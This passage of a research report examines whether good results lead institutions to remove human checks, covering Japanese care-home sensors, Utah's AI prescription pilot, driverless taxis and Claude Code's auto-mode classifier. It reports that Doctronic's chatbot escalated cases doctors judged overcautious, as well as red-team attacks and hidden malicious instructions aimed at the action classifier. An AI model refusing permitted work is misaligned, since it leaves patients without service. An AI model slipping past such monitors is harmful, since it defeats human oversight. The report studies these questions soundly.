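During the first trial, the homes kept enough staff on the premises to meet the legal standard, but the surplus workers waited without working. This protected residents and made it a supervised trial. If several people had needed help at once, or a sensor had failed, more staff were available than the ratio in the table counts. Q-line workers were also care workers, and a home could presumably call on them in an emergency. Without them, home B's ratio would have been 3.62:1 instead of 3.30:1.

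For residents, the ministry's common list of trial outcome measures covered daily functioning, behaviour linked to dementia, motivation and wellbeing. It did not include falls, injuries or delays in answering calls for help. Even if it had, the trials covered 17 homes and lasted a few months, so such events might have been too rare to compare.

The ministry also looked for what distinguished the homes that managed with fewer staff. It found no significant correlation between staffing and the technology used, the mix of residents, staff characteristics or the use of care assistants. A sample of 17 could easily miss a real relationship. Still, the ministry could not predict which homes could run safely with fewer staff, or show that the technology was the reason they could.

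### The 0.9 rule

From the 2024 fiscal year, private care homes that meet certain conditions may employ 0.9 full-time-equivalent staff for every three residents who need care. For a home with 90 residents the calculation is:

90 ÷ 3 × 0.9 = 27

The home therefore has to fill 27 posts instead of 30. At 40 hours a week each, the other three posts would provide about 17 hours of work a day, less than one person on duty around the clock.

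The new limit is 3.33:1. The ministry justified it by the highest ratio in the trials, 3.30:1, so the rule allows slightly fewer staff than any home had tried, even with surplus staff nearby. In a home of 90, the difference is only about a quarter of a post. At the trial average of 2.88:1, the same home would have about 31 staff, compared with 27 under the new limit. The ministry based the limit on its most successful case and relied on local tests to stop other homes from cutting staff too far.

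It described those tests in a March 2024 notice to local governments, *「指定居宅サービス等の事業の人員、設備及び運営に関する基準」等における生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設等に係る人員配置基準の留意点について* (2024). A home must put a sensor in every room, give all care staff on a shift a way to talk to or message each other, and use software for care records. Residents or their families must consent to the sensors and can have them switched off. The home must also divide tasks clearly and set up a committee that includes care staff.

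A trial of at least three months follows, at normal staffing. As in the first government trial, the surplus workers wait in the building. The committee looks at accidents and near misses, considers regular rounds for residents at particular risk, and checks whether staff are overworked at certain hours. The home needs daily equipment checks, regular training, and people who can arrive within about 30 minutes in an emergency. It must then show four results by comparing measurements from before and after the trial:

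- Care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care.
- Residents' scores for wellbeing, daily life and cognition have not fallen.
- Total working hours and overtime have both gone down.
- Care workers' psychological strain and motivation have not got worse.

A home that passes files its results with the local authority and may not staff below the level it reached in the trial. A home that managed 3.2:1 stays at 3.2:1 unless it runs another trial. The committee must keep meeting at least every three months, and the home must repeat the four checks and report at least once a year.

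These conditions are much stricter than a general cut to 3.33:1 would have been. On their published scores, homes M and N would probably have failed to meet them, and Q might have too. Each home also has to produce results with its own staff and residents, so it cannot rely on Sompo Care's success.

The trial has weaknesses in what the home measures and when. The four results do not include the number of accidents. The committee has to study accidents and try to prevent more of them, but the home can still pass if they increase. The home also collects the evidence itself, even though it saves money if it passes. The local authority checks the committee's minutes and can ask for the original questionnaires.

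A home measures the four results while the surplus staff still work there, and may operate without them only afterwards. The next compulsory measurement can be up to a year later. The notice also doesn't specify what must happen if the home then fails. It has no explicit reinstatement trigger, a condition set in advance that restores a withdrawn human check.

### The case for fewer staff, and the objections

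The ministry mainly argued that homes could not find enough workers. A standard that a home cannot meet does little for its residents, and the home may have to leave rooms empty. Supporters also argued that reorganisation gives residents more of the staff's attention. Homes in the trials reported using the time saved for walks, conversation and recreation, and staff in the first trial said that residents slept better because fewer people came in to turn them. A smaller team with better equipment could provide better oversight than tired workers rushing between rooms.

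Some members of the Regulatory Reform working group thought the ministry was too cautious. They wanted it to include special nursing homes and to allow further cuts as soon as trials supported them. The ministry replied that residents and rules differ between types of home, and that each type needed its own trials first.

Other members of the committee that advises on care fees warned against treating lower staffing as the goal. They pointed out that averages hid large differences between homes, and that some staff had reported more strain. They also wanted measures of residents' safety and dignity, because the existing indicators mostly measured efficiency.

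Care workers had raised similar objections before the trials began, in an emergency survey that the Japan Association of Certified Care Workers ran over the New Year of 2022. Miyazaki (2022) reported the results in *「【緊急】介護施設等における人員配置基準のあり方等に関する調査」報告*. The most common kind of objection was that sensors only detect problems, so somebody still has to answer the alarm, change the resident or help them to the toilet. Several respondents expected more alarms to mean more work. One feared that staff would leave bedridden residents lying in their rooms unless a sensor showed something abnormal, which is close to the complacency that laboratory studies describe.

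Many also said that 3:1 staffing was already too low. One wrote that well-run homes typically had about 2.5 residents per worker, which is close to where Sompo Care's 12 homes started. Others expected more falls, use of restraints and resignations, which would worsen the shortage. A few supported the change, arguing that Japan could not keep relying on more and more workers, or that staff lost days off under the present standard. One respondent who doubted the plan said that nobody had shown 3:1 to be the right ratio either.

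The survey is useful for the arguments it collected, but it does not measure opinion well. Only 87 of the 323 people asked (27 per cent) gave valid answers, and all of them were association delegates or registered supporters. Those who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply. Respondents were also reacting to reports of a 4:1 ratio of residents to staff, which would leave a home of 90 residents with 22.5 posts, a far deeper cut than the one the ministry adopted.

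Both the trials and the shortage contributed to the outcome. The company made its proposal and the cabinet set its deadline before the trials, so good results did not start the process. The ministry did cite those results when it chose 0.9, so they helped justify reducing human oversight, but they also seem to have kept the reduction well short of 4:1.

### Dementia group homes in 2026

In dementia group homes, residents live in units of five to nine people, and the standard is one worker per unit at night. In 2021, the ministry allowed homes with three units to have two night workers if the units were next to each other on one floor and staff had written safety procedures and regular drills. Its proposal, *認知症対応型共同生活介護（グループホーム）の報酬・基準について②* (2020), did not require sensors and cited making good use of the available workers as a reason, which suggests that a shortage can lower night staffing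 without any technology. By 2023, members of the fee committee were hearing that the arrangement had increased physical and mental strain, according to the ministry's *認知症対応型共同生活介護（認知症グループホーム）（改定の方向性）* (2023).

On 26 November 2026 the ministry proposed allowing one night worker to cover two units. The care-industry news site Joint reported the plan in *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も* (2026). The units would have to be close enough to run as one, for example side by side on the same floor. The home would need sprinklers or other legally required fire equipment, outside help in an emergency, support from a nurse at night, and sensors that alert staff. Joint did not list a three-month trial in each home among the conditions.

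The proposal could affect many homes. About 64 per cent of group homes have two units, according to the ministry's *認知症対応型共同生活介護（認知症グループホーム）* (2026), though not all would have a suitable layout. The proposal also goes much further than the earlier steps, because it would halve the night staff and leave one person responsible for up to 18 people with dementia.

Many committee members objected because they feared for residents' safety and the quality of care. They said that one person could not cope if two residents became ill at once, and would struggle to take a proper break. The member representing people with dementia and their families said that the plan was the opposite of what families wanted.

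The problem of simultaneous emergencies is easy to miss in the ministry's earlier figures, which total minutes of work. For its 2024 concession on group homes, which let an extra night worker count as 0.9, the ministry had fitted another curve to 16 observations. On that curve, direct care and rounds took about 245 minutes per night worker without sensors and 117 minutes with a sensor for every resident. Two units would then need about 234 minutes of work, which one person could do in a nine-hour night with time to spare.

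But an emergency can happen while the worker is busy. If the work came at random times, a lone worker would be busy for about 43 per cent of the night. With one worker in each unit, both would be busy at once only about 5 per cent of the time. This is a rough illustration, since a worker can break off a routine round, but it shows why average workload is a poor guide to how quickly someone can respond.

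Some members supported the proposal, while others asked the ministry to test the effects on safety and care first, using the sensors but keeping current staffing. Keeping current staffing would protect residents during the trial, but the trial could not fully show how one worker copes with no colleague in the next unit. The ministry has said it will continue the discussion.

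## What happened in the Japanese homes that adopted the technology?

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by the economists Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes and found that those that adopted sensors and lifting machines ended up with more staff. If the homes had bought the technology to manage with fewer people, they should have ended up with fewer staff.

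About 26 per cent of the homes had at least one care robot under the government's broad definition. The most common kind was a monitoring sensor, which 15 per cent of homes had. About 8 per cent had equipment for lifting and moving people.

### Using subsidies to isolate the effect

Comparing adopters with other homes can mislead. A home may buy a robot because it cannot find workers, and the robot would then seem to have reduced its staff. The researchers avoided this problem by using regional differences in subsidies. Japan's prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and each planned in advance how many robots it would support. The plans ranged from none to slightly more than one per nursing home. One extra planned robot per home was associated with an increase of about 43 percentage points in the chance that a home had adopted one.

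This method treats the plans as if they were assigned almost at random. If a plan affects staffing only by leading homes to adopt robots, any difference in staffing that results from the plans is an effect of the robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which supports this assumption. The assumption would fail if prefectures that were keen on robots also helped homes recruit in ways the researchers could not control for.

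The researchers estimated this relationship, where "robot" is 1 for a home with any robot and 0 for the rest:

ln(number of staff) = β × robot + other characteristics of the home and prefecture

Adoption then changes the number of staff by a proportion of e^β − 1. The table applies that formula to the published estimates.

| Staff group | β from simple comparison | β using subsidies | Change implied by the subsidy estimate |
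|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 0.04 | 0.28 | +32% |
| All nurses | 0.07 | 0.39 | +47% |
| All employees | 0.06 | 0.26 | +29% |
| Regular care workers | 0.03 | −0.08 | −8% (could be chance) |
| Non-regular care workers | 0.08 | 1.06 | +189% |

The estimated staffing increases are implausibly large. Eggleston and colleagues say the number of non-regular care workers, who have temporary or part-time contracts, roughly doubled, but their estimate implies that it almost tripled. An average home had about 12 such workers and would have gained more than 20, which is hard to believe when homes usually bought a monitoring device. It is easier to believe that staffing rose at all, because the simple comparison also shows that adopters had slightly more staff.

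The estimate for regular care workers is compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 per cent to a rise of about 17 per cent. This uncertainty matters for human oversight because permanent workers probably know better how each resident normally looks and behaves. Adoption also made homes about 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem, which would help to preserve that knowledge. In the raw figures, however, the gap was only two points, with 31 per cent of adopters and 33 per cent of other homes calling retention a problem.

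These results suggest that homes did not simply replace staff with machines. Special nursing homes in the survey averaged 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse, while the law allowed three. The 1.2 figure counts each part-timer as a whole worker, so it overstates how far homes could have cut staff. Even so, many homes probably had room to make cuts, and adopters as a group do not seem to have done so.

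But a home that replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers raises its headcount by one without giving residents any more staff time. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues leave open whether staff time per resident rose or fell. The survey also did not measure how residents fared. Stanford University (2026) nevertheless announced that the study found robots could help "without necessarily displacing workers or lowering care quality". The claim about quality rests mainly on the higher number of nurses and better retention.

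The 2017 survey also cannot show what homes do once the legal minimum falls. The ministry made its first staffing concession in 2018, so at the time of the survey a home could not use sensors to justify having fewer staff than the rules required. The survey covered non-profit nursing homes, whereas the 0.9 rule of 2024 applies to private care homes.

### Jobs, falls and pressure ulcers in later surveys

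Three of the same economists ran their own surveys in early 2020 and early 2022, the second after the ministry had lowered minimum night staffing for special nursing homes. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that a 10 per cent increase in robots was associated with about 0.24 per cent more staff. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses. The association was again mostly with non-regular workers, and fewer employees left as homes adopted more robots.

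These effects are much smaller than the 2017 estimates and more plausible, but they are correlations. Homes with more monitoring and lifting robots also had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. A home that is doing well can afford both to buy equipment and to hire people.

The later surveys did cover residents' outcomes. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that homes with robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which develop when someone lies in one position for too long. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another American think tank, reports a 26 per cent drop in pressure ulcers and a 7 per cent drop in falls at night.

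Fewer pressure ulcers suggest that staff, or machines, kept turning residents regularly, which is some reassurance that routine care had not declined. But they are little evidence of how quickly anyone noticed a sudden illness. Night falls are closer to what a monitoring sensor is meant to prevent, and the reported improvement was small. According to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute, homes with mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. Frail residents may have attempted more with the robots' help.

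### Few homes use the lower ratio

The ministry's August 2026 paper for the committee on care fees counts only 27 private care homes that local governments had reported as filing to use the 0.9 rule by mid-January 2026, nearly two years after it began. About 6,100 homes of this type billed the care insurance system in May 2026, so fewer than one in 200 had filed to use the lower staffing requirement.

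Lack of equipment only partly explains why so few homes use the lower ratio. In April 2026, 892 private care homes received the higher of two bonuses for improving productivity, about 33 times as many as used the lower ratio. To earn this bonus, a home needs the same kinds of equipment that the lower ratio requires, and data showing shorter working hours with no loss of quality.

The ministry surveyed care providers between September and November 2025 and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35 per cent. The 479 private care homes that had not filed for the lower ratio could give more than one reason. Of these homes, 39 per cent said that using several technologies was difficult, 38 per cent said they were not considering staffing at that level, and 27 per cent found it hard to demonstrate the required effects on quality and staff strain. While 6.5 per cent were considering an application,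 27 per cent had no plans to consider one and 44 per cent did not know.

The tests also put homes off. In February 2026 the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council objected that staff had to record their work every ten minutes under 24 headings. It also pointed out that a home could fail because a resident fell ill and temporarily needed more care, or because one month had more working days than another. The council asked the ministry to simplify the records and allow for such changes. If the ministry makes the tests easier, more homes may apply, so the low take-up in 2026 could partly reflect safeguards that the ministry later loosens.

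Low take-up weakens the argument that validation leads institutions to remove human checks. The trials helped persuade the ministry to permit lower staffing, but very few homes used the permission, and many of the others did not want to. However, the figure of 27 does not include every staffing cut, because a home with more staff than the law requires, as every home in the original trials had, can make some cuts without applying.

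The ministry's paper does not count the homes that use the relaxed night rules. The nearest figure is that 90 of the 2,705 providers using monitoring sensors (3.3 per cent) said they had reduced the number of staff on duty at night. Some of those 90 may have had more night staff than the minimum and so did not need the relaxed rules. The ministry also oversampled providers that claimed technology-related bonuses, so the share among all sensor users could be lower.

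### Fewer visits to residents' rooms

Changes to night rounds were much more common. Of the same 2,705 providers, 40 per cent had replaced regular rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, 36 per cent had made rounds less frequent, and 21 per cent had limited which residents or areas the rounds covered. Providers could choose several answers. A quarter had changed nothing. When the ministry asked about residents who need visits at night, 78 per cent said they still made regular rounds. Another 20 per cent made no regular rounds and instead went to individual rooms when, for example, a sensor reacted.

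Human oversight can therefore fall even when the number of workers stays the same. The ministry's March 2025 report on follow-up trials describes this happening in some of nine private care homes that used the lower ratio or planned to. One home in Fukuoka had sent staff into each room every two hours at night to check that residents were breathing. After it installed sensors that track vital signs, staff made fewer visits and looked at the monitor more. The home reported saving 120 minutes of work across two floors and about 5,000 steps for its staff. It also reported one fewer fall a month, but that is too small a change in a single home to credit to the sensors.

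At a home in Saitama, staff stopped making their two-hourly visits except in urgent cases and checked residents on smartphones instead. The home wrote this into care plans, and all the families agreed.

A home in Kanagawa went furthest in replacing human checks. It cut its night shift from four workers to two, each covering two floors, and replaced rounds in person with checks of the sensor readings. But the home noted that the sensors were not sensitive enough and sometimes lagged, so they could not fully replace visits. It planned for staff to decide in meetings which residents still needed them. This is the clearest case in the ministry's material of an institution withdrawing human checks while knowing the technology's limitations.

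The follow-up trials could not show how such a home copes entirely on its own, because extra workers stood by to help, as they had in the original trials.

In a separate trial of night sensors in ten facilities during the 2025 fiscal year, the ministry again mainly measured staff time. Over a ten-hour shift, the time each worker spent on direct care, rounds and moving around fell by about 102 minutes in special nursing homes, 69 in geriatric health facilities and 60 in dementia group homes. A third of staff agreed that they made fewer room visits on their rounds, and a third agreed that this disturbed residents' sleep less. Staff at some facilities said they no longer had to run along the corridors, because they could see on a screen what was happening. In its August 2026 paper, the ministry cited the time savings when it asked what further steps to consider for night work with sensors. Three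 months later, it proposed letting one night worker cover two group-home units.

### Accidents and staff strain

Providers generally think the sensors help. In the 2025 survey, 74 per cent of those that had bought sensors said the devices helped prevent accidents and near misses, and 78 per cent said they helped reduce physical or mental strain on staff. Only about 1 per cent said they had seen none of the benefits they had hoped for.

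The answers on accidents were weaker when the ministry asked 3,162 providers what effects they had noticed while receiving either productivity bonus. Of these, 22 per cent said accidents and near misses had fallen, although 61 per cent still reported less strain. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since a provider can believe a sensor prevents accidents without having seen accidents fall. Neither question produced a count of accidents. Near misses are also a poor measure of safety when staff make fewer visits, because workers who enter fewer rooms see fewer near misses.

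The ministry has limited information on working conditions in homes that use the lower staffing ratio. Eight of these homes reported average overtime of 1.3 hours a month, compared with 4.0 hours for providers with the higher productivity bonus and 6.8 hours in a general survey of care workplaces. This suggests that homes can operate with fewer staff without longer hours, although they must reduce overtime to qualify for the lower ratio, so low overtime is expected among those that do.

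### Machines that needed looking after

New equipment that works badly can also reduce the attention residents receive. The anthropologist James Wright (2023) examined this in the book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, based partly on fieldwork in a care home. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, an association for the anthropology of ageing, Wright describes spending seven months there. Wright watched how staff worked before the home had robots, while they used them, and after the robots were gone. The home tried three kinds: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal meant to comfort them; and Pepper, a humanoid. Wright calls the home's attempts to adopt them failures.

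In a passage reproduced in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright observes that the robots "themselves required care". Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them constantly during use and put them away afterwards. A worker minding a robot has less time to notice how residents are doing. This problem differs from complacency because it can occur even when no one trusts the machine too much.

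Wright studied one home, but the ministry's survey suggests that similar equipment often disappoints elsewhere. About 19 per cent of providers that had bought lifting equipment no longer used it. The share was the same for communication devices but only 2 per cent for monitoring sensors. Wright's account is therefore a poor guide to sensors, since most homes that buy them keep them, and nearly all of those use them every day. Staff are more likely to become complacent about a device that is useful enough to keep.

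### Did carers become worse at observing residents?

The employment studies and the ministry's 2025 survey did not measure how well carers notice a change in someone's breathing, colour or mood, so they provide no direct evidence of whether this skill declined.

Managers think sensors keep staff better informed. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 managers about care robots, and 77 per cent agreed that monitoring robots help workers understand and keep track of residents' behaviour. In the ministry's survey, 48 per cent of providers with a productivity bonus said it had become easier to know how residents were doing at night. Both answers are about what staff know while the sensors are working, so they don't show how well staff could judge a resident's condition without them.

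Where homes have largely stopped making night rounds, staff could plausibly lose some of their skill at assessing residents, particularly if they work mostly at night and so get less practice than their daytime colleagues. Workers who join after a home has dropped its rounds may be the most affected, because they may never learn to judge a sleeping resident's condition without a sensor.

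## Where else has good performance led to fewer human checks?

Good trial results were only one of Japan's reasons for lowering its staffing requirements. It is also hard to tell whether good performance caused the reduction in human checks on prescription renewals in Utah, driverless taxis, coding agents and an Israeli military targeting system. It did so only if the decision-makers relied on that performance and would otherwise have kept the checks.

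### Prescription renewals in Utah

American law generally lets only licensed medical professionals prescribe drugs (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In January 2026, Utah waived its rules for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot interviews patients and decides whether to renew a drug they already take. The chatbot can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

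Utah planned from the start to reduce doctors' checks on the AI's prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a doctor approves every renewal in phase one before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI issues the prescription and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians review only a random sample. Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on from phase one, but the letter doesn't include how the state will measure it.

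Other accounts give conflicting figures for the first step. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean many more reviews. If the threshold is 250 patients, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 78 per cent chance of not appearing before real-time review ends.

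Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure came from urgent-care cases rather than renewals, so results from the first five months of the pilot are more relevant. The table applies the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* to 1,000 requests.

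| What the AI did | What doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor did not | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor was satisfied with the information | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed this was necessary | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

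The 22 requests in the third row show what the human check currently adds. In phase one, a doctor can ask for a blood test before the patient gets the drug, but in phase two the prescription would already have gone out before a doctor reviewed it. If doctors checked a random 10 per cent in phase two, they would see about two of the 22. Fierce Healthcare says the 10 per cent sample begins in phase two, but the state's letter appears to promise a review of every prescription in that phase.

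Most of these disagreements may be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team had found weaknesses that could be exploited through deliberate misuse, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

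The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, contains the best argument for reducing the human check. Reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so a clinician's disagreement with the AI does not show that the AI was wrong.

But agreement is an uncertain measure of safety. The reviewers were approving recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised the figure. They were also Doctronic's own doctors, and Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the AI's work is approved. Utah has started an independent evaluation, which should help.

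Despite the pilot's good results, doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch. The state had also removed a drug from the list and asked for outside validation of the company's data. According to Perrone, Doctronic expected in July 2026 to move soon to fully automated renewals.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians objected to renewing any prescription without a doctor reviewing it at the time, because a request for more of the same drug can be a sign that a patient is getting worse. The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a doctor was reviewing every decision. That was a good reason in phase one, but it will no longer apply if the pilot succeeds and moves past that phase.

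The system may also change before anyone relaxes the check. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had judged 31 per cent of its escalations overcautious. Doctors would then have validated a more cautious version than the one that works with less review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state said it was not rushing to reduce the caution. TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, who warned that vendors can change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at first.

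Utah has extended the approach to other companies. The Utah Department of Commerce set a first review stage of 250 requests for Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions. By October the state had four such pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI write first prescriptions for acne. Its stages, listed in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), are more precise than Doctronic's.

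| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each one in advance | Two doctors independently approve each one in advance, for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | A clinician reviews soon after the AI issues it | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients |
| 3 | Clinicians check a random sample | A doctor checks 10 per cent each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

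To advance, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Whether a system reaches 95 per cent can depend on how agreement is counted. The first doctor accepted 91 per cent of Doctronic's recommended renewals, but 97 per cent were accepted by at least one of two doctors.

Utah has made good performance a condition for fewer human checks, but as of the seventh month it had not reduced them for Doctronic. If it does, the link between good performance and fewer checks will be unusually clear, because the state wrote the rule before it had the results.

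### Driverless taxis

A safety driver in a test car can take the wheel when something goes wrong, which protects people on the road but hides what the car would have done next. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, therefore simulated the rest of each such event. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts the simulated collisions alongside real ones over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Only about 65,000 of those miles had nobody at the wheel.

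Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the public in October 2020, the same month it published an analysis of its safety record there. Remote staff took over part of the driver's role. They respond when a car requests guidance, but they do not watch every journey or drive the car.

Later results mostly supported the decision. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with figures for human drivers and found that the driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes. Despite this low crash rate, the taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded many of the violations, so people outside the company provided a human check that the cars no longer had.

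The remote check also failed that month, during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo's taxis met so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the staff, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Waymo said it had introduced these requests as an early precaution and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to help cars proceed more decisively during power cuts. Waymo thus responded to the overloaded human check by planning to ask for human help less often.

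Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without a monitor, but kept monitors in other cars. Tesla had not published an analysis of the Austin service comparable to Waymo's. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the monitors would be gone from much of Austin by the end of 2025.

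Waymo's published methods make it plausible that good performance led it to remove its drivers. But the company judged its own results, and it could not run a profitable taxi service with the cost of two people in every car. For Tesla, the public record shows only the order of events. A promised date and competition with Waymo could explain the change just as well as the monitors' experience.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

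Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to an isolated environment, which took work to set up, or by turning off all permission checks.

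Many users of an AI agent stopped approving each action as they gained experience. The Decoder reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The gradual rise is consistent with trust building through good results.

Anthropic's alternative explanation in the same study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that some people may have taken time to set up the product as they wanted, since it asks about every action unless the user changes its settings. People who dislike supervising an agent closely may also have stopped using it, which would leave a more trusting group among the experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often than new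 ones, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The figures show that step-by-step approval declined with experience, but not that success caused all of the decline or that users got worse at detecting problems.

Anthropic then replaced the prompts with auto mode, in which a separate automated classifier reviews each action before it runs. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

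Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. In a more telling experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring, and approving the command did no damage.

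Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Person blocked the command | Person approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

People caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 per cent. Together they would have caught 943, so adding a person who reviewed as these testers did would raise the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 at their overall detection rate. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people as well.

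People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the experiments on attention, in which steady performance and rare errors both made people miss more.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a working engineer faced with a command that would delete a customer database might well do better than 13.6 per cent. The experiment compares the classifier with people clicking through a long series of prompts, so it doesn't show how well people could review a few consequential actions. Other data from Anthropic suggest that users pay more attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

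Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each group.

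Tests against deliberate attacks were more mixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of that protection came from the models, not the new check.

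Human checks were often already absent when auto mode was introduced. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of prompts were moving towards skipping the checks entirely, so for them the classifier added a safeguard.

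This case has the clearest evidence of the four that test results led to the removal of a check, because Anthropic published the results as its reasons. Convenience and output also mattered. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users at companies completed about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The company would therefore have had a commercial reason to interrupt users less even if the classifier had performed no better than they did.

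The agent's good performance probably contributed indirectly. It made most prompts uneventful, so people began to approve them by habit, and Anthropic then measured how little the approvals caught. In this way, complacency can give an institution a sound reason to remove a check. Anthropic only had to conclude that users weren't checking the agent, not that it was safe enough to run unchecked.

Auto mode keeps some human review. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval, which is a small-scale reinstatement trigger. But the trigger responds only to actions the classifier catches, so if the classifier got worse at recognising danger, it would block less and the trigger would be less likely to restore human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.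 In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had held a meeting about a series of outages and told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI had contributed to the outages. The case suggests that visible failures can lead a company to restore human checks, but senior engineers who approve many changes, most of them sound, may face the same fatigue as Claude Code's users.

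### Practitioners who expect to step back

Similar plans exist in industries where people still approve what AI does. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026, from fields including telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. Nearly all said the current default is a human in the loop, who approves the AI's work. Many expected to move to a human on the loop, who supervises without controlling each step.

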